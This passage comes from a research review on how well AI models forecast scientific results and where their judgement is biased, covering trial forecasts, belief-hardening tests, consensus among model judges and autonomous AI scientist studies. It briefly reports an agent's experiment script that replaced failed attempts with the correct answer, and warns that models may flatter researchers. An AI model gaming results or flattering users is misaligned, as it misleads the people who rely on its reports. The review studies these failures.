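| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| Simple statistical model | 0.556 | 0.566 | 0.507 |

Claude's training data ends in June 2026, so only the last column is free of possible hindsight. Its score of 0.824 there is impressive but is based on only nine stopped trials, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 0.94. The newer trials may also have been harder to predict, so the drop may not be entirely due to memory.

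Fezzi checked whether memory explains Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, whose training data ends in December 2025. If it did, the lead should have been larger on trials that ended between the two models' cutoffs, whose results only Claude's training data could include, than on trials that ended after both. Instead, Claude led by 0.01 on the first group and by 0.24 on the second.

These forecasts provide little evidence about whether the drugs work, because only one of the nine stopped trials cited an interim analysis. The others stopped for reasons such as funding, recruitment or drug supply.

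Wang and colleagues asked the more useful question of whether a treatment would show a significant benefit. They tested older models on trials that first reported results after August 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 74% (averaging the accuracy for each possible answer) when predicting whether a treatment would beat its comparator, compared with 68% for a small neural network trained on past trials. The two models scored about 58% when predicting whether a trial would meet a given endpoint, and the network again scored 68%.

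Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80% on endpoint questions from an earlier set, whose results it could have seen in training. Wang and colleagues present the drop from that score as a possible sign of contamination. But GPT-5, which they didn't suspect of having seen the results, fell almost as far, from 78% to 58%. Probably the earlier set was easier, or the scores varied by chance, since that set had only about 80 endpoint questions.

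### What automated forecasts of replications found

Replications suit forward tests because the organisers can keep the outcomes secret. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran such a test with 30 unpublished replications. In mixed markets, people traded predictions alongside simple programs trained on 402 earlier replications. These markets matched or beat program-only markets except in marketing and education. Each field had only five studies, so those exceptions could easily be chance.

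The Center for Open Science ran a larger public competition in three rounds. Teams used automated methods to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate.

| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top- and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
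| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUROC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second. Teams had received the first round's outcomes to train on, which may have helped. Still, the organisers wanted Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before treating such forecasts as a practical way to assess research.

In the third round, the forecasts separated good claims from bad ones almost as well as before but were less well calibrated. The Center suggests that teams expected a replication rate about 10 points too high because they had learned from the earlier rounds. That explains only a little, because making otherwise calibrated forecasts 10 points too high adds just 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier score. The claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour, and there were only 41 of them.

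Human forecasters have done fairly well on the same kind of task. In the project that replicated the 164 papers, two groups of them were right 76% and 78% of the time, while none of the three automated methods was consistently effective. Those methods were older than the ones in the competition, and neither the project's results nor the competition's show how well a current language model can do alone.

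### What models predicted about unpublished experiments

In 2024, language models predicted neuroscience results better than neuroscientists did on a test called BrainBench. The models were right 81.4% of the time and the 171 human participants 63.4%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies. However, a high correlation can occur even when the predicted sizes are wrong, because predictions that are all double the real effects still correlate perfectly with them.

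In newer studies, models predict the size of an effect. Vivalt had six models predict the results of economics experiments first made public in 2026, after each model's knowledge cutoff. With effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time for five of the models, and 65% of the time for the oldest, GPT-5.1. On these questions, recent models' predictions were informative and close to calibrated, although Vivalt chose studies with unusually detailed plans, whose results may be easier to predict.

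In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used results they had produced for the study, so no model could have read them. Language models proposed 288 changes to machine learning programs, half intended to help and half to harm, and five models predicted the effect of each. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right 82% of the time, with an R² of 0.49 between its predictions and the real effects. Kimi K3 did worst, at 69% and 0.13.

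A forecaster who can't foresee everything should make cautious predictions, so even an ideal one would appear to underestimate large changes when its predictions are compared with what happened. Bansal and colleagues use this comparison to conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because predictions rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change in the best case. For perfectly calibrated predictions, that slope would equal R², which is 0.49 here. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change per unit of predicted change, 0.49/0.61 = 0.80, so when Claude predicted a change of 1, the actual change averaged about 0.8. By the same calculation, all five models predicted changes that were too large.

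Results are weaker in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. These scores aren't comparable with BrainBench's, since many of the questions asked for a number or a written answer. The models are about a year old. Claude Opus 4.5 has a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, so its training data could include some of the papers.

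The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. They rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A forward test should therefore ask specialists how confident they are as well as which result they expect, because a model that gives every expert prediction the same weight would miss the difference in reliability between them.

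## Can bias be detected when nobody knows the answer?

Every test in the previous section needs a known outcome, and some questions won't have one for decades. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of bad judgement in a model's answers alone. They check whether its beliefs change in predictable directions, whether its answers are consistent with each other, and how well it predicts what other models will answer.

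### The martingale test

Someone who expects to believe a claim more strongly after reading a study already has a reason to believe it more strongly now. Suppose a scientist gives a hypothesis a 40% chance of being true and plans an experiment that will be positive 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result, which has a 44% chance, would raise the belief to 73%, and a negative one would lower it to 14%. The expected later belief is 0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14 = 40%, the same as the scientist's current belief.

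Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The belief may move a long way, but its owner can't predict the direction. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test by fitting a line to many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M should be zero. The table shows three imaginary readers who start with the same beliefs about four questions.

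| Question | Before reading | Reader A, after | Reader B, after | Reader C, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 35% | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Slope M | | +0.35 | 0 | −0.35 |

The starting beliefs lie −30, −10, 10 and 30 points from their average, and Reader A's beliefs change by −10, −5, 5 and 10 points. Multiplying each distance by its change and adding up gives 700. Dividing by the sum of the squared distances, 2,000, gives 0.35. Reader A's beliefs harden, since high ones rise and low ones fall. Reader B's beliefs move by 10 points each time, but a line through the starting beliefs doesn't predict which way. Reader C drifts back towards 50%, as people who overreact to new information tend to do. (A real test needs far more than four questions.)

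A slope above zero shows that there is a fault, but not whether it is in the model's first answers or in its reasoning. Suppose a model starts at 60% on claims of which 80% are true and at 40% on claims of which 20% are true, then reasons its way to 80% and 20%. The slope is +2, yet the Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, because the first answers were too close to 50% and the reasoning corrected them. A negative slope is also ambiguous, because a model that starts out overconfident and then reads good evidence will move back towards 50% even if it weighs that evidence perfectly.

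### Beliefs harden when models only reason

He et al. tested six models, all now old, on three kinds of question: forecasts of events, opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference accepted a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and assigned a probability to each step.

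With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was above zero in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject. The average slope per step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. If a model starts 50 points higher on one forecast than on another, each step widens the gap by about 2 points on average, which can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the average slope, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. In debates about forecasts, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero, although those estimates were noisier.

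On forecasting questions, the combinations with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a slope near zero went with a score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 with a score slightly worse. The slope is therefore a useful warning sign. He and colleagues say that hardening causes the loss of accuracy, but a weak model could harden its views and forecast badly for some other reason. They note as a limitation that they did not demonstrate this link on the conference papers.

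The judge, GPT-4o, is another weak point because it was instructed to give its own probability after each step. Part of the slope may therefore reflect how GPT-4o reacts to a one-sided argument. Two people rated a small sample, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.88 and 0.72, which supports the judge's ratings but doesn't rule out this effect.

Noisy measurement can also distort the slope. If a measured starting belief is too high by chance, the measured change will be too low by the same amount. When such noise makes up a tenth of the variation in starting beliefs, even a perfectly rational believer gets a slope of −0.1. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. They had five frontier models choose batches of experiments on problems such as improving a protein or a catalyst, and gave them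 the results after each batch.

The corrected slopes were below zero, and the models' beliefs changed most after the first batch. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data, as Igoe and colleagues found for single results. Overconfident first guesses could explain part of this pattern. The result is compatible with the hardening that He and colleagues found, because their models mostly reasoned without new information. A model may become more committed to a position as it reasons without new data, yet still abandon that position too readily when given some.

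### Do the answers fit together?

Mutual predictability measures how well a model's other answers predict a given one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, take a set of questions with proposed answers, hide one answer, show a model all the rest as examples, and record the probability it gives to the hidden one. They repeat this for every answer and add up the logarithms:

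mutual predictability = Σ ln P(answer i | question i, all other questions and answers)

If each of four answers has a 90% probability given the other three, the score is 4 × ln(0.9) = −0.42. If each has only a 50% probability, the score is −2.77. A higher score means the answers seem to follow a single idea.

Answering "true" to everything would also score well, because the pattern is easy to continue. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same sum. A computer can then search without an answer key for the set of answers that fits together best.

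On questions about common misconceptions, a model trained on answers chosen to fit together reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct answers. So fitting answers together can lead a model away from popular errors, at least when its training text also includes the corrections. The method did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

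*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why this works. It shows that, within a broad family of methods, choosing the most coherent answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy if the model's starting assumptions approximate well whatever produces the right answers. On an open question, we don't know whether they do. If the training text favours one hypothesis too strongly, the most coherent answers may favour it too.

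A set of answers can also be coherent because it follows some idea other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether political statements were factually correct. They tried a range of methods that work without correct labels for the task, including one that repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back as examples. Nearly all the resulting labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. They list human beliefs as another feature that labels might follow instead of truth. They also point out that such failures can go unnoticed, since people use these methods where they have no labels to check against.

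### Asking a model about Copernicus in 1543

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes an imaginary language model in 1543, trained on large amounts of church text. A user asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The model could think he is probably right but say no because the user is a clergyman, which would be dishonest. It could believe he is wrong because his idea contradicts the Pope, and say so. That answer would be honest, but the model wouldn't have looked for the truth. Or it could reason that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope, and say that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts new observations.

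(The example is anachronistic, as the Church did not condemn the theory until 1616.) The honest "no" would do well on mutual predictability, because each of the model's answers makes the others more likely. If the Earth stands still, for example, the Sun must circle it and the stars must turn once a day. Giving the theory a low probability would not have been foolish in 1543 either, decades before the telescope. The last two answers differ mainly in their reasons, so a test that recorded only probabilities could miss the difference.

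The study lists seven ways to fail at truth-seeking and found promising measures for six.

| Failure | Proposed measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion | a model grades the answer, using a debate | fair agreement with people |
| Avoiding anything that might offend | same | same |
| Repeating common wisdom | same | same |
| Confirmation bias | martingale slope | predicts worse forecasts |
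| Sycophancy while reasoning | opposing points that the model raises after a user backs a false answer | fewer opposing points |
| Inconsistent beliefs | mutual predictability | tracks public rankings of chatbots |
| Claims too vague to test | how much the answer helps another model predict web search results | failed |

The measure of repeating common wisdom comes closest to the biases in this report, but it scores whether an answer offers new insight or just applies familiar ideas, and a familiar idea can still deserve 95% confidence. The grader's scores correlated with people's at about 0.6, roughly as well as two committees agreed on papers at a 2021 conference. However, the grader is itself a language model, and the study doesn't establish whether the agreement would survive if developers trained models to score well. The rankings used to check mutual predictability are based on people's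 votes for the chatbot answers they prefer, which are an imperfect stand-in for truth.

Improvement on one measure often did not carry over to the others. When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Instructions that improved forecasts did not tend to improve judgements of papers. A developer who reduces hardening therefore can't assume that the same model now repeats common wisdom less often. However, training that rewarded models for raising the considerations found in human-written texts brought large gains on other measures. It seemed to help models think of more points rather than judge them better.

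### Asking models to predict each other

Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method, seems better suited to the problem because it can overrule a majority. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that each person states what they believe and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method favours answers that are more common than people predicted.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a simple version of the method with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, while only 80% say it. "No" therefore gets 20% of the answers against a predicted 8%, so the method selects "no". This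 works because the minority who know the answer also know what mistake the others will make.

*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu, 2026) tested the method by having four language models judge 871 code-review items. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but the methods improved calibration, cutting the average error by 21% to 32%. Liu attributes the lower accuracy partly to shared training data, which leaves the models without independent information. The panel may also have been too small, because the method needs at least 16 respondents according to the 2024 account. In *Machine Truth Serum* (2019), a version built for ordinary classification programs beat majority voting.

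If four models were trained on the same mistaken textbook, there is no informed minority among them. Each will give the same wrong answer and correctly predict that the others will too. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that five open models predicted each other's votes much better than they judged what was true. On 100 questions about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, no way of combining their votes beat chance. Some pairs also agreed more often than chance would predict when asked to pick A, B, C or D after a string of random characters, so shared facts can't be the only cause of their agreement.

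On 35 expert-level questions, reversing the truth-serum rule gave the right answer 80% of the time. But these questions were selected because models of the time got them wrong, so any rule that goes against the models will appear to work, just as doubting every expert would on a set containing only questions where expert opinion was later reversed. The result is therefore not evidence that minority views tend to be right.

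Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding judges to a panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the formula for grouped claims in the previous section, the ten judges count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, a thousand judges would count as fewer than five.

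Agreement between models is still informative on some questions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), taking a vote among one model's own answers gave 36.7% accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, while choosing the solution that different models agreed on gave 56.7%. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that are wrong can give different answers, but if the question is which of two hypotheses is right, all the models that choose wrongly will agree with each other.

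Unanimous answers can still be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight first-round answers agreed, and found that between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three standard tests, and 79% on a much harder one. Showing the model retrieved evidence against its answer helped to distinguish wrong answers from right ones without an answer key. The model abandoned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones, so it still kept most of the wrong answers. Simply telling it to play devil's advocate changed no answers.

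### Why the answers alone can't show consensus overweighting

The model imagined in the first section, which assigns a probability of 99% to every claim that experts accept and 1% to the denial of each, would pass these tests too. Its probabilities don't change when it reasons, so its martingale slope is zero. A few of its answers are enough to predict the rest, and it correctly predicts that similar models will agree with it. Showing that 99% is too high still requires a record of how often the experts were right.

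A variant of the martingale test could get somewhat closer. A rational believer's changes of mind should be unpredictable from anything it already knew, including expert opinion. Nobody seems to have tried it, but a researcher could put a poll of specialists in the prompt from the start, record the model's probability before and after it reasons, and regress the change on the share of specialists who support the claim. A slope above zero would show that reasoning moves the model's probability towards the majority view without any new evidence.

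It would still not show that the model ends up too close to the majority. If 80% of claims with that much support hold up, a model that raises its confidence from 70% to 80% is correcting an error, but one that goes from 80% to 95% becomes overconfident.

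## What do these biases do to AI-assisted research?

If a model assigns a hypothesis a probability of 80% when the evidence supports 60%, the error does little harm in a single answer. It can do much more harm when many laboratories use the same model to choose what to read and test, and when their papers become training text for the next model.

### From a probability to a research programme

*When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes two AI research systems that appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Co-Scientist, which runs on Google's Gemini models, searches papers and databases, then proposes, criticises and compares hypotheses. Robin also analyses laboratory results and suggests the next experiment. For an eye disease that damages central vision, Robin proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris. After the first experiments, it recommended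 measuring gene activity in treated cells and later picked two more drugs to try.

If such a system starts by assigning too high a probability to one mechanism, it may look up papers on that mechanism, propose drugs that act on it and interpret unclear results as support for it. This is a risk of the design, but Thakur doesn't report that it happened. People can interrupt the process, as they do with Co-Scientist by deciding which proposals to test, but they sometimes delegate that decision to AI too. *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) mentions a protein design competition in which the organisers' AI prompt determined which entries went to the laboratory.

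The starting probability also affects which results people believe. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is three times as likely if the leading hypothesis is false. A laboratory that gave the hypothesis a 60% probability should lower it to 33% and has reason to turn to the rival, while a laboratory that started at 80% should lower it only to 57% and would carry on. This matters more when people don't have time to check every result. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents worked for a few weeks and produced results that the researchers thought would take months to review in full. People who can check only a few results will probably choose ones that look plausible, and they may ask a model which those are.

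The papers then become training text. Suppose laboratories publish on two hypotheses in the ratio in which a model recommends them, and developers keep retraining the model on the growing literature. Let E be the ratio of recommendations when both hypotheses have equally many papers, and k the strength of popularity bias, as defined earlier. The ratio of papers, R, settles where

R = E × Rᵏ, which gives R = E^(1/(1 − k))

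If the evidence alone would make the model recommend the leading hypothesis twice as often as the alternative, the literature settles at 2.7 papers to 1 when k is 0.3, 4 to 1 when k is 0.5, and 32 to 1 when k is 0.8. If k reaches 1, the ratio keeps growing. A weak popularity bias therefore does little damage through this loop, but a strong one can give a hypothesis with a modest advantage almost all of the papers.

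### One model in a hundred laboratories

Suppose 100 laboratories study a disease, and exactly one of two hypotheses about its cause is right. The evidence supports a 60% probability that the leading hypothesis is right. A laboratory that studies the right hypothesis has a 5% chance of finding convincing evidence for it, and one that studies the wrong hypothesis finds none.

Suppose 100 laboratories use a model that gives the leading hypothesis an 80% chance of being right, when the actual chance is 60%. If each laboratory tests the hypothesis the model rates higher, they all test the leading one. The field will almost certainly succeed if that hypothesis is right, but no laboratory will find anything if it is wrong, so the field has a 60% chance of success.

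If each laboratory instead uses its own model, with an error just as large but independent of the other models' errors, half the models output an estimate of 80% and half output 40%. About 50 laboratories then test each hypothesis, and the field's chance of success rises to 92%, although no laboratory has a more accurate estimate than before.

Correcting the shared model's estimate from 80% to 60% would not help here, because every laboratory would still pick the leading hypothesis. The size of the error matters when laboratories consider more than which hypothesis is more likely. For example, if they compete to be first, some may prefer a less likely hypothesis because few others are working on it. The last two rows of the table show where laboratories end up if each moves to the hypothesis that gives it the best chance of making the discovery first.

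| How laboratories choose | Model's probability for the leading hypothesis | Testing the leading hypothesis | Testing the rival | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the likelier hypothesis | 80%, shared | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Test the likelier hypothesis | 60%, shared | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Test the likelier hypothesis | 80% or 40%, independent | about 50 | about 50 | 92% |
| Compete to be first | 80%, shared | 93 | 7 | 72% |
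| Compete to be first | 60%, shared | 63 | 37 | 92% |

With competition, the overestimate alone sets the field back 20 percentage points, because it makes the rival look like a poor bet. Real laboratories also differ in equipment and training, which spreads them out regardless of a model's advice.

Shared errors also make agreement look more convincing than it is. Averaging the 100 independent estimates would typically give a result within about 2 points of 60%, while averaging 100 copies of the shared estimate would still give 80%. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. With the correlation of 0.21 that researchers found between the errors of ten model judges, the average of 100 estimates would typically be off by about 9 points.

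### Do discussions between models help?

Scientists correct some of each other's errors by arguing, and groups of models could in principle do the same. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared groups of models with 100 recorded groups of people who discussed a logic puzzle. The puzzle shows several cards and asks which ones to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side". For this rule, the answer is the cards showing vowels and odd numbers. Each model agent started with the answer that one of the people had given before the discussion.

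Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement. Groups of DeepSeek V4 Flash agents fully agreed 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. When Shao made the famous puzzle harder to recognise by replacing its letters and numbers with neutral words, the reasoning agents agreed in 98.7% of all 100 groups, and in 74.0% of the groups they agreed on a wrong answer.

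In another comparison, discussion made unanimity much weaker evidence that an answer was right. When the chat agents couldn't see each other's messages, 31.0% of groups ended up unanimous, and 85% of those were right. When they could see the messages, 87.0% ended up unanimous, and only 63% of those were right. Discussion raised the share of all groups that agreed on the correct answer from 26.3% to 55.0%, but it also raised the share that agreed on a wrong one from 4.7% to 32.0%.

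It's hard to say how far this applies to science. Most of the data come from one model and one puzzle, and Shao chose to focus on the 45 groups after seeing the results. The planned comparison of all 100 groups gave a bigger gap, but silent participants inflated it. In a classroom test with only five groups, about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents agreed less than people did.

### 936 studies by autonomous agents

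*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger test. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined small open language models, so anyone could check a result by running the code.

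The agents checked results well when they did run or read the code. In their audits, they reproduced every headline claim they tested. During a pause in refereeing, an agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One script had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. An objection was therefore only 1.1 times as likely for a broken draft as for a corrected one, which makes it almost no evidence of a flaw (0.4 decibans). Many of the criticisms were still worth following up. When another editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the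 120 minor ones.

The agents were also bad at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect exists. Models rarely propose null hypotheses, as an earlier section described, so they may be reluctant to predict the absence of an effect and still infer it too readily from a nonsignificant result.

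Because many agents ran on the same families of models, they shared blind spots. Torres reports that one team in the protein design competition had a similar experience when it used a separate agent as a reviewer. The reviewer helped, but it shared assumptions with the agents it was reviewing and could not guarantee correct results.

The evidence that the agents had few new ideas is mixed. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports far fewer novel concepts than in human research. But in a blinded comparison with 202 matched human preprints, two Gemini models rated the agents' papers only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale, and 2.01 points higher for rigour. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replications. These ratings deserve little weight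 in either direction, because all 21 text-only judging set-ups that the researchers tested failed a sanity check using text with its words scrambled.

The larger gap between human and agent research comes from work on continual learning, teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers accepted at major conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. A proposed fix beat the best existing method in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. But conferences select papers partly for new methods that beat old ones, while nobody had filtered the agent studies. The agents also earned as much credit for negative results as for positive ones. Comparing the agent studies with all the papers people submitted would probably narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it.

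Maier reports that in controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores explored less and tended to follow whichever approach was ahead early on. Seeing the same results can therefore concentrate effort in the imaginary laboratories, much as using the same model does.

People who build such systems have noticed the problem too. Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, writes that fully autonomous agents have a "limited ideation radius" and tend to improve the current idea in small steps. Ha makes this claim to motivate a new system, so it reflects a builder's experience more than a measurement. Pfister (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, reports a more encouraging result: another autonomous system consistently beat the best human methods on problems from conference papers. This shows that the system can make progress on known problems. AI reviewers also rated its papers higher than human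 ones, but the trouble with text-only referees makes those ratings less impressive.

### When AI overturned what experts believed

A model may also miss a discovery because it assumes that nobody could make it. Willison (2026) reproduced the prompts that Anthropic researchers had used to find weaknesses in two cryptographic systems. In one prompt, a researcher complained that models tend to think such a problem is impossible "so they don't try". With enough encouragement, the model found the weaknesses. This is only one researcher's remark, but the bias it describes would never appear in a list of results, because the model would not have attempted the problem.

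Later in the year, another Anthropic model made such an attempt without encouragement. Computer scientists had long believed that nobody could substantially speed up two basic calculations. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Researchers hypothesized that no method could lower these exponents, and used the hypotheses to argue that many other problems are also hard.

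*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that rely on a related hardness assumption. The model instead found an algorithm that breaks that assumption, in a session with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result.

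The decades of failed attempts that had seemed to support the experts' belief were not independent, because people tended to use similar techniques. The new algorithm modifies a 1982 method that uses an identity published in 1981, so both had been available for over forty years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this kind of approach with other algebraic identities, without success.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a weaker counterexample. It concerns polyhedra, which are shapes like cubes but in any number of dimensions, and holds that a fairly short path along the edges always connects any two corners. The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recounts that OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November, after an open collaboration had tried in 2010 to settle the question either way. But experts had no consensus to overturn. Huiberts, in *The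 poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true and others false, and that most would not have bet on either. In the terms used earlier, the disproof filled a gap, while the 3SUM result was a reversal. (On the same day, OpenAI also released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, another problem that Kalai had worked on with a large group.)

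The 3SUM result is strong evidence that training on a field's papers doesn't confine a model to the field's beliefs. It is weaker evidence about the model's probabilities, because nobody reported what probability the model gave the hypothesis beforehand. A model could give a widely believed claim far too high a probability and still refute it, if something led it to try.

### Does proof checking explain the difference?

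With a proof checker, the starting probability has almost no effect on what people end up believing. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts, and the checker rejects the failures. Huiberts hasn't read the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture but accepts it because the proof checker Lean has certified it.

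A single experiment in biology often can't settle whether an unlikely hypothesis is true. Suppose a hypothesis has a 1% probability of being true, and an experiment gives a positive result 80% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A positive result raises the probability only to 14%. Whether anyone pays for a second experiment then depends on how plausible the idea seemed at the start, so a bias towards familiar ideas can stop the research there. The second experiment may also be slow. The lecanemab trial took 18 months, and experts still disagree about whether its result matters.

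The 936 studies partly support this explanation, since the agents judged work well when they ran the code and badly when they only read the text. But the agents produced few new methods even though code could check nearly every result. Checking therefore explains well which results survive, but explains less well where new ideas come from, and something else must have contributed. Mathematicians had already posed the Hirsch problem and defined what would count as an answer, whereas the agents had to find a question worth asking within a broad topic. The models were also different.

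Even a proof checker leaves some work to people. It confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper. Torres notes a gap between the two in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. Mathematicians have also organised a project to extract a readable argument from a verified proof that nobody yet understands.

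### Will commercial pressure fix it?

Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that people should work early on improving AI's judgement. He thinks it may lag behind other abilities because people who do forecasting or policy analysis get weaker feedback than engineers, have to combine messier information and face more political pressure. Engineers usually find out whether what they build works, and can often model it precisely. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives the example of coding agents, which are good partly because programmers can easily tell what works.

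Finnveden argues for starting early because the outcome may depend on the starting point. People with poor tools for judging evidence find it harder to recognise better ones, so bad judgement can sustain itself, and so can good judgement. People may also be more willing to accept a new method before they know its results. A drug company that believes in amyloid might agree today to use a well-tested model to rank its projects, but refuse after seeing that it ranked amyloid last.

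Companies may fix these biases anyway. Drug developers, for example, lose money on false leads and will pay for better advice. General progress also seems to help. Newer models were less swayed by expert labels than older ones, and most of the recent models that forecast economics experiments were close to calibrated. Finnveden warns that commercial investment and greater computing power could make much specialised work obsolete within a couple of years. He therefore favours projects that benefit from more computing power and that companies have little reason to pursue, such as automatically writing and resolving huge numbers of forecasting questions, and working out how to train models on text from before a chosen date. He argues that even if the methods don't last, the people who developed them will have learned how to improve later models.

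The objection is convincing where customers soon discover mistakes. A firm that sells bad forecasts of drug trials will lose clients within a few years. The objection is less convincing for errors that an entire field shares, because the buyer suffers only a small part of the harm. In the imaginary field of 100 laboratories, one that wants only to find something has a 3% chance of doing so if it tests the leading hypothesis and a 2% chance if it tests the rival. It has no reason to pay for a model that would recommend the rival, even though the field needs someone to test it. Competition to be first changes this calculation, but the shared overestimate weakens the effect of competition.

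Commercial pressure can also bias models' judgements. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence* warns that developers may train models not to express concerns about AI development, and that models may flatter users instead of advising them. The paper is about advice on the risks of AI, but models may also flatter researchers, for example by telling a laboratory director that a favourite hypothesis is probably right.

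### What a research group can do

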